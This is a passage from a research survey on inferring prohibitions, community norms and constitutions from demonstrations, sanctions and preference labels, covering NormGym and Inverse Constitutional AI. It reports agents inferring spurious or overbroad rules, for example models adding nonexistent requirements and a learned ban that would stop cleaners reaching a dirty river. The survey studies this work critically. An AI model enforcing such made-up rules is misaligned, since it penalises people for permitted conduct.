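Simulated robots that fully obeyed the learned formula broke the true one in 1.3% of runs. The figure was 18.5% for a task that required visiting three regions in order, and the average over four tasks was 7.8%. Training an agent to obey a formula adds more errors. When agents had to insert a peg into holes tilted at new angles, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule, mostly by very small amounts.

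Because the formula is readable, a person can find a mistake that doesn't show up in the violation rate. The learned formula puts the ban on red inside the "until" clause. Under the usual definition of "until", a robot that starts in a green region has already satisfied the formula and may drive through red.

As in ILP, people chose the vocabulary. Cho and colleagues gave the program the distances and forces that appear in the true rules, so it only had to combine them.

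### When something else explains the detour

The conclusion about the nurse depends on assuming that an unconstrained nurse would open the files 70% of the time. Suppose this nurse likes phoning because the laboratory staff mention anything odd about a sample, and would phone 95% of the time without any rule. Ten calls in a row would then have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and no rule would be needed to explain them. An observer with the wrong reward function would become more certain of the false prohibition with every call.

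*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes assuming known rewards as often unrealistic and presents CoCoRL, a method that doesn't need them. CoCoRL accepts a new way of acting if its average features are a mixture of those in safe demonstrations of different tasks. This guarantees safety but doesn't identify what is forbidden, because it also excludes harmless behavior outside the range of the demonstrations.

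Even without a ban, a nurse who trained before the laboratory's files went online may phone out of habit, and a new nurse may phone because they don't know that the ward computer can open the files. Oren and Meneguzzi rule out ignorance by assuming that everyone shares the same plan library. Scobee and Sastry treat demonstrations as independent in their formula, but ten calls by one nurse may reflect a single habit, so calls by ten nurses are better evidence. An observer can also tell the nurse about the short route and see whether the nurse still phones.

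The accuracy of an inferred prohibition also depends on the demonstrator's skill. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) estimated the position of a boundary at −3 from a single demonstration by each of two simulated robots. The estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for the other, whose demonstration was further from optimal. The second estimate would forbid a strip of ground that the true rule permits.

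Even when something did block the better route, it may not have been a rule. Scobee and Sastry count anything that removes an option as a constraint, whether it is a speed limit of 100 km/h or an engine too weak to accelerate faster than 4 m/s². If the nurse's password doesn't work on the laboratory's files, the phone calls look the same as they would under a ban.

### Prohibitions that the demonstrations cannot reveal

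The fact that skilled actors avoid an action is evidence of a prohibition only if they would have gained from taking it. A clinic may forbid staff to email records to private addresses, but if nurses never have a reason to do so, they behave the same with or without the rule. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an expert never takes an action that would yield more reward than their own choice, that action must violate a constraint, since otherwise the expert could have done better. If the action would not yield more reward, no constraint is needed to explain the avoidance. Many different sets of constraints therefore fit the same expert, and more demonstrations of the same task do not narrow them down to one.

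*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) infers one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. People may avoid a corridor on one errand simply because it is of no use to them. If they also avoid it on an errand where it is the obvious shortcut, that is much better evidence that it is off limits.

Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to produce examples of violations without anyone having to commit one. They first learn from the demonstrations how a robot moves, then make small random changes to the demonstrated actions and simulate the results. They prove that any altered sequence that would earn more reward than the demonstration must break a constraint, if the demonstration was the best one permitted and the reward and predictions are correct. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707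 of their combined area, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also used data from possibly unsafe behavior. Because the changes are small, the method finds only prohibitions near the demonstrated paths.

### Moving a prohibition to a new setting

An inferred rule is most useful when it also applies to new people and circumstances. Yue and colleagues compare two ways of representing what the expert avoids: as an outright prohibition, or as a penalty subtracted from the reward. In their example, one path earns 2 but passes through a forbidden state, and a safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.5 explains this choice, because it reduces the forbidden path's value to 0.5. If the rewards in a new setting are 2.5 and 0.5, the forbidden path is still worth 1 after the penalty, so an agent will choose it. An outright prohibition would still block it. Fines have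 the same weakness as penalties, since they stop deterring people when the gain from the offence is large enough.

In four simulated grids, policies that relied on learned penalties became unsafe when the researchers raised the reward and made movement less predictable, while those with explicit prohibitions stayed safe. Prohibitions take more data to learn. If future rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, the researchers' upper bound on the data needed is about 100 times higher for prohibitions than for penalties. The safety guarantee covers only what is forbidden in both settings, and only rules that allow no violations.

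These methods may not recover the original prohibition. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who must not hit a tree. A driver who never hits the tree also never gets into a position where a crash is unavoidable, for instance by approaching too fast to stop. The demonstrations therefore fit a ban on crashing and a broader ban on all such positions equally well. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the broader ban. In their simulations, the inferred forbidden region around the same obstacle was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one.

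Suppose a clinic requires staff to close all records by 6:00 p.m. A nurse who needs 30 minutes to update a record never opens one after 5:30, so an observer may infer that opening records after 5:30 is forbidden. Enforcing that rule would block permitted work by a colleague who needs only five minutes to update a record.

Qadri and colleagues note that earlier research mostly used agile robots, for which the two bans nearly coincide, so it may have made transfer look easier than it is. They suggest, but have not yet tested, learning a constraint from each of several actors with different abilities and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. There is already evidence that variety helps when inferring reward functions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs that rewards transfer if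 the demonstrations come from sufficiently different environments, and show that choosing those environments carefully greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. At the clinic, the slower nurse's records suggest a limit of 5:30 and the faster nurse's suggest 5:55, so keeping only what both avoid gives a limit of 5:55, within five minutes of the real one.

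## Inferring community norms from conduct and sanctions

A newcomer to a clinic who sees a supervisor scold a nurse can tell that the nurse probably broke some norm, even without knowing what the nurse was trying to do. But the newcomer still has to work out which of the nurse's recent actions or omissions the supervisor objected to.

### From a rebuke to a rule

Around 2010, Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues designed software agents that learn the norms of a simulated society from sanctions. An agent watches the others until it notices a sanction, collects the events that came shortly before it, and looks for an action that also preceded other sanctions.

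Suppose the newcomer has noted what happened in the five minutes before each of ten rebukes and, for comparison, in 90 five-minute periods that did not end in a rebuke.

| Action | Periods before a rebuke (10) | Other periods (90) | Share followed by a rebuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opened a record | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Someone left a screen unlocked | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Someone made a phone call | 3 | 27 | 10% |

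Opening a record comes before more rebukes than anything else, but only because staff open records all the time. Of all the periods, 10% ended in a rebuke, and the share was the same for periods in which someone opened a record. It was 80% for periods in which someone left a screen unlocked, so a ban on leaving screens unlocked is the best candidate. The ban doesn't explain two of the rebukes, which may have enforced a different norm. Two unlocked screens drew no rebuke, but the supervisor may not have noticed them.

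The five-minute limit also affects the result. If the supervisor finds an unlocked screen an hour later, the cause falls outside the period and the newcomer will blame something else. A longer period would include the cause, but also many more irrelevant actions.

People violate an obligation by failing to do something. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, simulated a restaurant in which customers were expected to tip. A customer who leaves without tipping has still ordered, eaten and paid as usual, so an observer can identify the missing tip only by comparing the sanctioned visit with visits that nobody sanctioned. Their agent identified the tipping norm using association rule mining, which finds events that tend to occur together. It could also drop or modify a norm as it observed more.

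### Bayesian rule induction

When almost everyone complies with a norm, there are few rebukes to learn from. The experiments in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) used no sanctions. The learner infers norms by observing what others do and working out which norms would make that conduct likely.

The agents live in a simulated world adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of test games from Google DeepMind. They gather apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and a role, such as farmer or cleaner. Norms in this world take two forms:

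- A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a spot that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within the next 20 steps.

An agent violates an obligation if the trigger occurs and the goal is not met before the deadline. The language has no form for permissions, so an exception can only appear as an extra condition on one of the other two forms.

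Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate norms by combining such conditions with different numerical thresholds. The learner updates its belief in a set of norms *N* by Bayes' rule:

P(*N* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *N*) × P(*N*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*N*) is the learner's belief in *N* before it sees the latest actions. To estimate P(actions | *N*), the learner works out how valuable each available action would be to someone who pursues their own interests and also wants to obey *N*, and treats more valuable actions as more likely.

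This calculation assumes that all the other agents share the same norms and know them for certain. That is often untrue, since some may be newcomers too. But with this assumption, the learner doesn't have to work out what each individual believes and can combine evidence from everyone it watches.

Even so, 68 candidates can form 2⁶⁸ different sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. The learner therefore uses a mean-field approximation, which updates the probability of each norm separately, as if no other norm existed. This reduces the task to 68 short calculations but causes errors when norms overlap.

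### One update with numbers

In the experiments, each norm had an initial probability of 0.05. An apple was worth 1, violating a prohibition carried a penalty of 1, and the probability of an action was proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose an agent stands beside an apple on someone else's land and can either take it or leave it. For simplicity, leaving it is worth 0, and the small penalty for moving and any later consequences don't count.

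If no norm forbids taking the apple, the agent leaves it with probability *e*⁰/(*e*⁰ + *e*¹), or 0.269. If a norm does forbid it, the violation cost cancels the apple's value, so both actions are worth 0 and the agent leaves the apple with probability 0.5. Seeing the agent leave it therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.5/0.269, or 1.86. This raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.098, and the probability from 0.05 to 0.089.

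| What the learner has seen | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.050 |
| One apple left alone | 0.089 |
| Five left alone | 0.539 |
| Ten left alone | 0.963 |
| Ten left alone, then one taken | 0.947 |

The last row is calculated the same way. The probability of taking an apple is 0.5 under the norm and 0.731 without it, so one theft multiplies the norm's odds by 0.68. In the main experiment, the learner obeyed a norm once its probability reached 0.95. With that threshold, it would adopt this norm after the tenth apple left alone, abandon it after the first theft, and adopt it again after one more apple was left alone. Under Scobee and Sastry's method, the theft would rule out the norm permanently.

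### What the learner got right and wrong

In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents practise five norms. Within 300 steps it was confident of most of them, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner, for which its confidence averaged only 0.4. Farmers had to run after their cleaner to hand over the apples, and the learner often took this difficulty as evidence that the norm did not exist.

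With longer observation, the learner accepted more of the five norms that the experienced agents practised, but a smaller share of the norms it accepted were correct. After a quarter of the time, it had accepted 25% of the five, and 47% of all the norms it had accepted were among them. By the end, these figures were 83% and 32%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute some of the surplus to overlapping norms. Their candidates include seven versions of the cleaner's obligation to clean the river, each applying at a different level of dirt from 30% to 60%. A cleaner who always acts at 30% also seems to obey the versions for 40% and 50%. The learner considers each norm alone, so it tends to accept them all. If it compared whole sets of norms, the 30% version would explain this conduct and the others would gain little support. The extra rules do little harm, since anyone who obeys the strictest version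 obeys the others too.

In a different and more serious kind of error, the learner came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents avoided that situation by cleaning the river regularly, and the learner mistook this for obedience to a ban. Enforcing this rule would stop cleaners from reaching the river when it most needed cleaning.

Another experiment tested whether norms survive as old agents die and new ones replace them. New agents learned a ban on picking apples where few were left, even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to disappear, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Most applied to a single role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which uncertain norms to obey every ten steps and often gave up an obligation halfway through, which left less evidence for the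 next generation.

When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started a group of three learners with no norms, the learners converged on some. Each tried out possible norms, and the others took this as evidence that the norms were real. Many of the resulting rules were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. An observer who arrived later could correctly report that the group followed this rule, although nobody had ever had a reason for it.

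### Norms between governments

Simulated agents follow norms that the researchers wrote, so it is easy to check what a learner has found. Records of real conduct usually come without a list of the correct norms. Murali and colleagues applied a similar Bayesian comparison to half a million sequences of events between governments, drawn from the GDELT database of news reports. They sorted events into 20 types, such as consulting, threatening or providing aid. Each candidate norm required or prohibited one type of event, either always or after a particular type of event by the same or the other government, which gave 1,640 candidates.

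Of the candidate norms, 173 explained the record better than the assumption that there were no norms, and 154 of those were obligations triggered by an earlier event. The best-supported candidate was an unconditional obligation to consult the other government. Governments did so in only 22.5% of the sequences, and about 1% of the failures to consult drew a sanction. The second-best was an obligation to respond to one consultation with another, which governments fulfilled about half the time.

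To check the top result, Murali and colleagues generated 58 artificial datasets from their statistical model without norms. Adding the obligation to consult improved the fit to the real data but worsened it for every artificial dataset, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't establish that the pattern is a norm. Murali and colleagues distinguish normal behavior, which people tend to show, from normative behavior, which people recognise as expected of them. They take the sanctions as some reason to think the obligations are normative, and call for social scientists to check the findings.

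The sanctions are weak evidence, however, because Murali and colleagues counted any later act of disapproval, rejection or reduced relations as one. Two governments that are already quarrelling will consult less and criticise each other more, even if neither thinks consultation is obligatory. Governments also break the rule in more than three-quarters of cases, almost always without consequence, so it describes a habit better than an enforceable duty.

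### Deleted and removed comments

Websites keep more direct evidence of sanctions because they record which comments disappear. In *Norm violation in online communities*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. They found that about 14% of the comments posted under Java and Python questions on one day in December 2019 disappeared within two months.

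Of 3,221 deleted Stack Overflow comments, 12% were expressions of thanks, 2% were apologies, and 2% were welcomes. Ordinary good manners encourage such courtesies, but Stack Overflow discourages them because they distract readers from technical information. The other 84% were categorized as "no longer needed", which reveals little about what a commenter should avoid.

These figures alone don't show that thanking someone leads to deletion, because Cheriyan and colleagues did not report how many expressions of thanks survived. If thanks also made up 12% of the surviving comments, they would be common before a sanction only because they are common everywhere, like the opened records in the clinic's table. The site's users discuss this norm openly, which is better evidence for it.

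Deletion is not always a sanction. Cheriyan and colleagues examined 19,872 comments that a program had flagged for containing a phrase from a list of abusive expressions. Moderators deleted 28% of them, commenters removed 9% after a moderator contacted them, and 18% stayed online. The remaining 45% disappeared for no recorded reason. The researchers think the commenters probably had second thoughts. Because the phrases were listed in advance and the researchers sorted them by hand into four kinds of offence, the results show how often people violate known norms and what happens next, but can't reveal a norm that nobody had thought of.

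A much larger study, *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), examined Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own moderators. It analysed 2.8 million comments that the moderators of 100 top subreddits removed over ten months, and used computational methods and human reading to identify norms at three levels. Macro norms apply in most of Reddit, meso norms in certain groups of subreddits, and micro norms only in individual subreddits.

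Comparing communities shows how widely an inferred norm applies, which matters to anyone who wants to enforce it. Pooling all the removals could make a micro norm of one very active subreddit look like a rule for the whole site. Someone who studied each subreddit alone, however, might miss a macro norm that is rarely violated. Even when communities are compared, removals also reflect what moderators happened to see and any bias in what they chose to punish.

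Later work on the same data included the comparison that the Stack Overflow study lacked. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes classifiers trained on both removed comments and a matching set that moderators left in place. The classifiers caught 99% of comments that violated macro norms. Classifiers can reach that rate by flagging far too many comments, so the researchers had crowd workers check a sample of those flagged. This method can be used to estimate how common violations are, but the classifiers do not provide a statement of the norm that users could follow.

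### Arbitrary rules as a test

AI models trained on a lot of text about human manners may know a community's norms without inferring them from its behavior. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five older models with questions about 30 short stories involving familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not cutting in line. The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. Because the norms were familiar, these scores don't measure whether a model could learn an unfamiliar one.

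Researchers test whether models can infer norms from conduct and sanctions by using "silly rules", which are norms that a community enforces even though their content doesn't affect anyone's welfare. Wynn and colleagues give dress codes and greeting rituals as everyday examples and cite research suggesting that such rules help keep a system of norms stable. Because the rules are arbitrary, a model that follows one must have learned it during the test.

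Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, present the most thorough test so far. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café or a library, where a hidden norm applies. There are 50 possible norms in four families:

- 12 concern access, such as a ban on leaving by the left door.
- 11 concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- 16 concern coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag.
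- 11 concern allocation, such as having a separate exit for each social group.

The newcomer is one of six to ten agents, each with its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red X marks the violator for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and gains 10 for reaching a goal. One of the other agents always ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe.

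The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step, the model receives an image and a description of the scene, chooses a move, and updates a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. It then carries its final statement, which it can no longer revise, into six test episodes, three in the same place and three in a different one. In every test, the shortest route to the goals violates the norm, so a model can't comply by luck. To achieve joint success, the model must complete the whole task without violating the norm.

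| Newcomer | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place | Task success, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best observed human performance | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Planning program that ignores norms | 0% | 0% | 100% |

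Four smaller open models had success rates of at most 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm, not obeying it. No family of norms was hardest for every model. Claude Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on coordination norms (66.7% against 20.8%) but worse on allocation norms (30.3% against 48.5%).

Li and colleagues wanted to show that people can solve the tasks, so their human figure is the best performance on each norm rather than an average. It doesn't measure how well a typical person would do. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a random half of the collection, which works out at four people per norm.

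### What the models learned from

The models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although violations continued to provide new evidence. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw others violate the norm, and almost never after it saw others comply. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

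In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. NormGym sanctions every violation immediately, so a single unpunished move of this kind was enough to refute the belief. Between steps 40 and 96, the model saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it gave up the belief only after its own move at step 96 drew a penalty.

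The design of the models' memory may have contributed to this pattern. Each model could see only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps that involved a sanction, so evidence of others' compliance soon disappeared. But 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so the ten-step record would have contained roughly 30 moves that contradicted the belief.

Even successful newcomers often stated rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to divide each model's final statement into separate rules and compare them with the true norm. For Claude Opus 5, 43% of the rules were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29% repeated general instructions about the task. In one case the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of.

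When an inferred rule includes requirements the community doesn't have, following it is only a small inconvenience for a newcomer, perhaps a few extra steps. Enforcing the rule against other people would do much more harm, because they would be penalized for harmless conduct. A rule can therefore score well on a benchmark that measures a newcomer's own compliance and still make a bad policy.

Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Before training, the model's joint success rate was zero. Training it only to choose permitted moves raised the rate to 2.0%, and training it only to judge other agents' moves left it at zero. Training it to do both raised the rate to 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes. Even then, the model hardly revised its beliefs when it watched others. The result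 is weak evidence of what training could do for a larger model.

NormGym is easier than real life in some respects, because each community has one norm that never changes, sanctions are public and immediate, and the other agents follow fixed scripts. A newcomer to a real workplace may not see a frown until a day later, or may never learn that a colleague has complained. But most workplace norms are less arbitrary than NormGym's, so general knowledge of how people behave would help.

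### Copying habits along with norms

Members of a community may share habits that aren't norms. Nurses at the clinic may all use blue pens because the supplier sends them, and a newcomer who copies them isn't following a rule. Li and colleagues tested whether a model would treat such habits as norms by giving all the background agents an additional habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. They used eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time. The model still had a perfect score on six of them, and it never identified the habit itself as the norm. It did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these cases, it misidentified the pauses as a system of queueing and giving way.

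Wynn and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Reading the Room*, an experiment in which AI agents debate exam questions and ignore a newcomer that breaks a hidden norm. The norms were 48 silly rules about writing, such as including a certain symbol or ending with a made-up word. A newcomer given only a record of earlier debates rarely learned the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet.

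They then added a component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. The most reliable version showed a language model some messages from established members and had it edit the newcomer's message to match. This version followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Another version wrote the norm down first and then applied it. It followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models tested, but only 12% and 6% of the time with the two weaker models. An error in the written rule affects every message that follows, and imitation avoids this problem because it needs no explicit rule.

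Success also depended on the kind of norm. The newcomers followed norms that required one small insertion about 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact number of repetitions only 17% of the time. Superficial details mattered too. With the same model and method, messages followed a norm to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

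Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members their own harmless habits. The better a system followed the real norm, the more it copied these habits. In one case, the norm required only a certain symbol, but the system's description of the norm also included another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether the models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers knew the limit, but most systems didn't drop the habits and did worse both on the exam questions and at following the norm. Gemma 4 31B's results on both fell by more than half.

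Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Li and colleagues tested a stronger model, and only on norms it had already mastered. Their red X also appears right after the offending move, whereas the reply "No response." in Wynn and colleagues' debates applies to a whole message and could refer to anything in it.

A newcomer can overcome this vagueness by experimenting. If established members' messages have four features in common, the newcomer can send four messages, each omitting a different feature. If the norm requires just one of the features, the group will ignore only the message without it. Wynn and colleagues suggest building future systems around the question of whether the group would still have sanctioned a message if one feature had been different.

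## Extracting a constitution from preference data

Preference pairs record choices but not the reasons for them. AI developers collect many of these pairs, and researchers have tried to infer from them the kind of written principles that developers otherwise draft by hand.

### Constitutional AI and the inverse problem

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The method replaces human labels in training with a language model's judgments under written principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of judgment. The judge receives a constitution, a user's query and two responses. It must consider only how well each response conforms to the constitution, ignoring length and fluency unless the constitution mentions them, and it may declare a tie.

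Someone still has to choose the principles. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Bai and colleagues chose theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution that partly overlapped with the company's own. Both approaches begin with principles that people state.

Findeis and colleagues begin with what people chose. They look for the constitution *c* that solves

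maximize agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)), with |*c*| ≤ *n*

Here *p*ₒ stands for the original labels and *p*_M(*c*) for the labels a language model M produces when it follows *c*. Agreement, or the constitution's reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two sets match. The limit of *n* principles, usually five, prevents the constitution from listing the answers.

The model M is part of this definition, because models can disagree about how to apply the same list.

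### One pair, from label to principle

The Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) algorithm solves the problem approximately, in five steps. One pair that Findeis and colleagues used consists of two funny stories about a person and a pet. In the first, a cat called Mr. Whiskers hides on top of the refrigerator and knocks down a stack of plates. In the second, a dog called Baxter drags his owner through a park after a squirrel. The label marks the cat story as better.

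1. Generate: A language model sees both stories and the label, and suggests rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. Each rule begins "Select the response that". A second prompt tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, so that it also suggests rules that favor flaws. From the dataset that contains this pair, the method produced "features a cat instead of a dog" and "involves a humorous pet-owner interaction".
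2. Cluster: An embedding model turns each suggestion into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The *k*-means algorithm then sorts the suggestions into *k* groups. "Features a cat as the pet" would probably join "features a cat instead of a dog".
3. Sample: The program keeps one suggestion from each group, picked at random.
4. Test: A language model applies each remaining principle separately to every pair in the dataset. It chooses one of the two responses or answers that the principle doesn't apply, and the program compares its choices with the labels.
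5. Filter: The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top *n*.

This dataset has 30 pairs, ten of which compare a cat story with a dog story. If the model applies the cat principle perfectly, it gets those ten right and none wrong, and the other 20 don't count. The principle scores 10 and applies to a third of the pairs, so it easily passes the filter. The humor principle should fail because both stories in each pair are funny, but in one run it ranked third in a constitution of five. Random choices on ten pairs get at least six right 38% of the time, so with many candidates, some will pass by luck. The cat stories may also have been slightly funnier.

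The ranking favors broad principles over precise ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. A principle that applies to 900 of them and is right on 495 scores 90. One that applies to 160 and is right on 120 scores 80, although it is right three times out of four. A principle that applies to 80 pairs and is right on every one falls below the 10% threshold. If emergencies made up 2% of a clinic's requests, this filter would remove the emergency exception however consistently the supervisor had applied it.

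### Planted rules and flipped labels

To find out whether ICAI recovers rules that are really there, Findeis and colleagues planted some. They generated three datasets of 30 pairs, each from three known preferences:

- The "neutral" dataset prefers cats to dogs, lemon to raspberry ice cream, and one shirt color to another.
- The "conventional" dataset prefers truthful, helpful and polite answers.
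- The "flipped" dataset has the same pairs as the conventional one but reversed labels, so that the false, useless or rude answer wins.

They also used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each labeled by four people. In each run they took the majority label, extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. They did this with the original labels and again with all labels flipped. The flipped test matters because a language model already shares most people's preferences, so a constitution can hardly improve its agreement with the original labels.

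The table gives average agreement over six runs. For the last column, Findeis and colleagues drew principles at random from the clusters, without testing or filtering them.

| Dataset | No constitution | ICAI constitution | Without testing and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, neutral | 38% | 87% | 52% |
| Planted, conventional | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| Planted, flipped | 0% | 84% | 31% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 73% | 68% | – |
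| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | 27% | 66% | 41% |

Testing and filtering clearly matter most, because a language model can suggest a plausible reason for any choice, and only comparing that reason with the other labels shows whether it applies more generally. The second generation prompt also matters for unusual preferences. With a single neutral prompt, agreement on the planted flipped dataset fell from 84% to 63%. Removing duplicates had mixed effects. Leaving them in raised agreement on the flipped AlpacaEval labels from 66% to 70%, perhaps because repetition helps overcome a model's own preferences.

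Scores on the planted datasets come from the same pairs that produced the constitutions, so they don't show how well the principles would work on new pairs. Three principles were too few to recover three preferences reliably. On the neutral dataset, agreement was 75% with three principles, 87% with five and 90% with ten. The best five-principle constitution had one principle about cats, two about ice-cream flavors and two about the color blue.

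Findeis and colleagues write that the color rule they planted in the data favors green, but their best and median constitutions both favor blue. Their instructions for generating the data list the preferred item first for pets ("cat", "dog") and ice cream ("lemon", "raspberry"), and they list shirt colors as "blue", "green". The labels may therefore have favored blue, in which case the method recovered the rule in the data and the written description is wrong.

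On flipped AlpacaEval labels, constitutions of five sentences raised agreement from 27% to 66% on pairs the method had not seen. But a judge that ignored the constitution and reversed its own choice every time would have agreed with 72% of the labels. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's preferences may make it adopt an "opposite persona", which then also reverses its choices on pairs that no principle covers. For example, one constitution tells the model to select the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", which may lead it to prefer bad answers generally. The increased agreement therefore shows that the constitution changed the model's behavior in the right direction, but not that each principle explains the labels it helped to reproduce.

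The model applying the constitution mattered as much as the principles in it. GPT-4o generated the constitutions, and when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them, it agreed with only 39% of the flipped labels, compared with 36% on its own. Claude 3 Opus reached 59% with the best constitution and 24% without one. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, GPT-4o reached 61% with a constitution and 34% without one. A small reward model trained on the same labels reached 50%.

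### Constitutions for individuals and groups

People with different preferences should get different constitutions. Findeis and colleagues extracted three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. One user had labeled 12 pairs and the other nine.

| Labels | No constitution | Own constitution | Other user's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
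| User A, 12 pairs | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| User B, 9 pairs | 89% | 94% | 80% |

The percentages represent small gains in the number of labels reproduced. User A's constitution reproduced about 11 labels instead of ten, and user B's reproduced 8.5 on average instead of eight. There were too few labels to set any aside for testing. Some principles describe a single conversation, such as one on providing context about the word "plagiarism" and another on the history of the Beatles. These explain a label the user has already given but don't help predict the next one.

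In a second study, Findeis and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with annotators from many countries. People born in one region (group A) ranked the language model Mistral-7b unusually high, and people born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. They took 30 pairs in which group A had preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which group B had rejected Llama-2-7b. Using group A's own constitution reproduced 77% of its labels, compared with 58% using none. For group B, the figures were 61% and 57%. Group A's principles mostly favored concise answers, while group B's often favored more detail.

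In group A's 30 pairs, however, the winning response always came from Mistral-7b. Any trait that distinguishes this model's answers from the others would reproduce the labels, whether or not the annotators cared about it. Conciseness is therefore a reasonable guess at what group A liked about Mistral-7b. Pairs of long and short answers from the same model could test it.

A test with more data gives better evidence that constitutions can capture different standards. The method extracted one set of constitutions from 100 labels that favored helpful responses and another from 100 that favored harmless ones, and GPT-4o-mini used each to judge 1,000 new pairs. Each kind improved agreement on its own type of data but transferred poorly to the other.

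### Principles that are too specific

The Beatles principle shows a weakness in the first step. The model works from only one pair at a time, so it can base a principle on details that don't recur in other pairs. Later steps discard principles but never rewrite them. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) gives the example of a principle to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Random sampling can then choose such a principle to represent a whole cluster.

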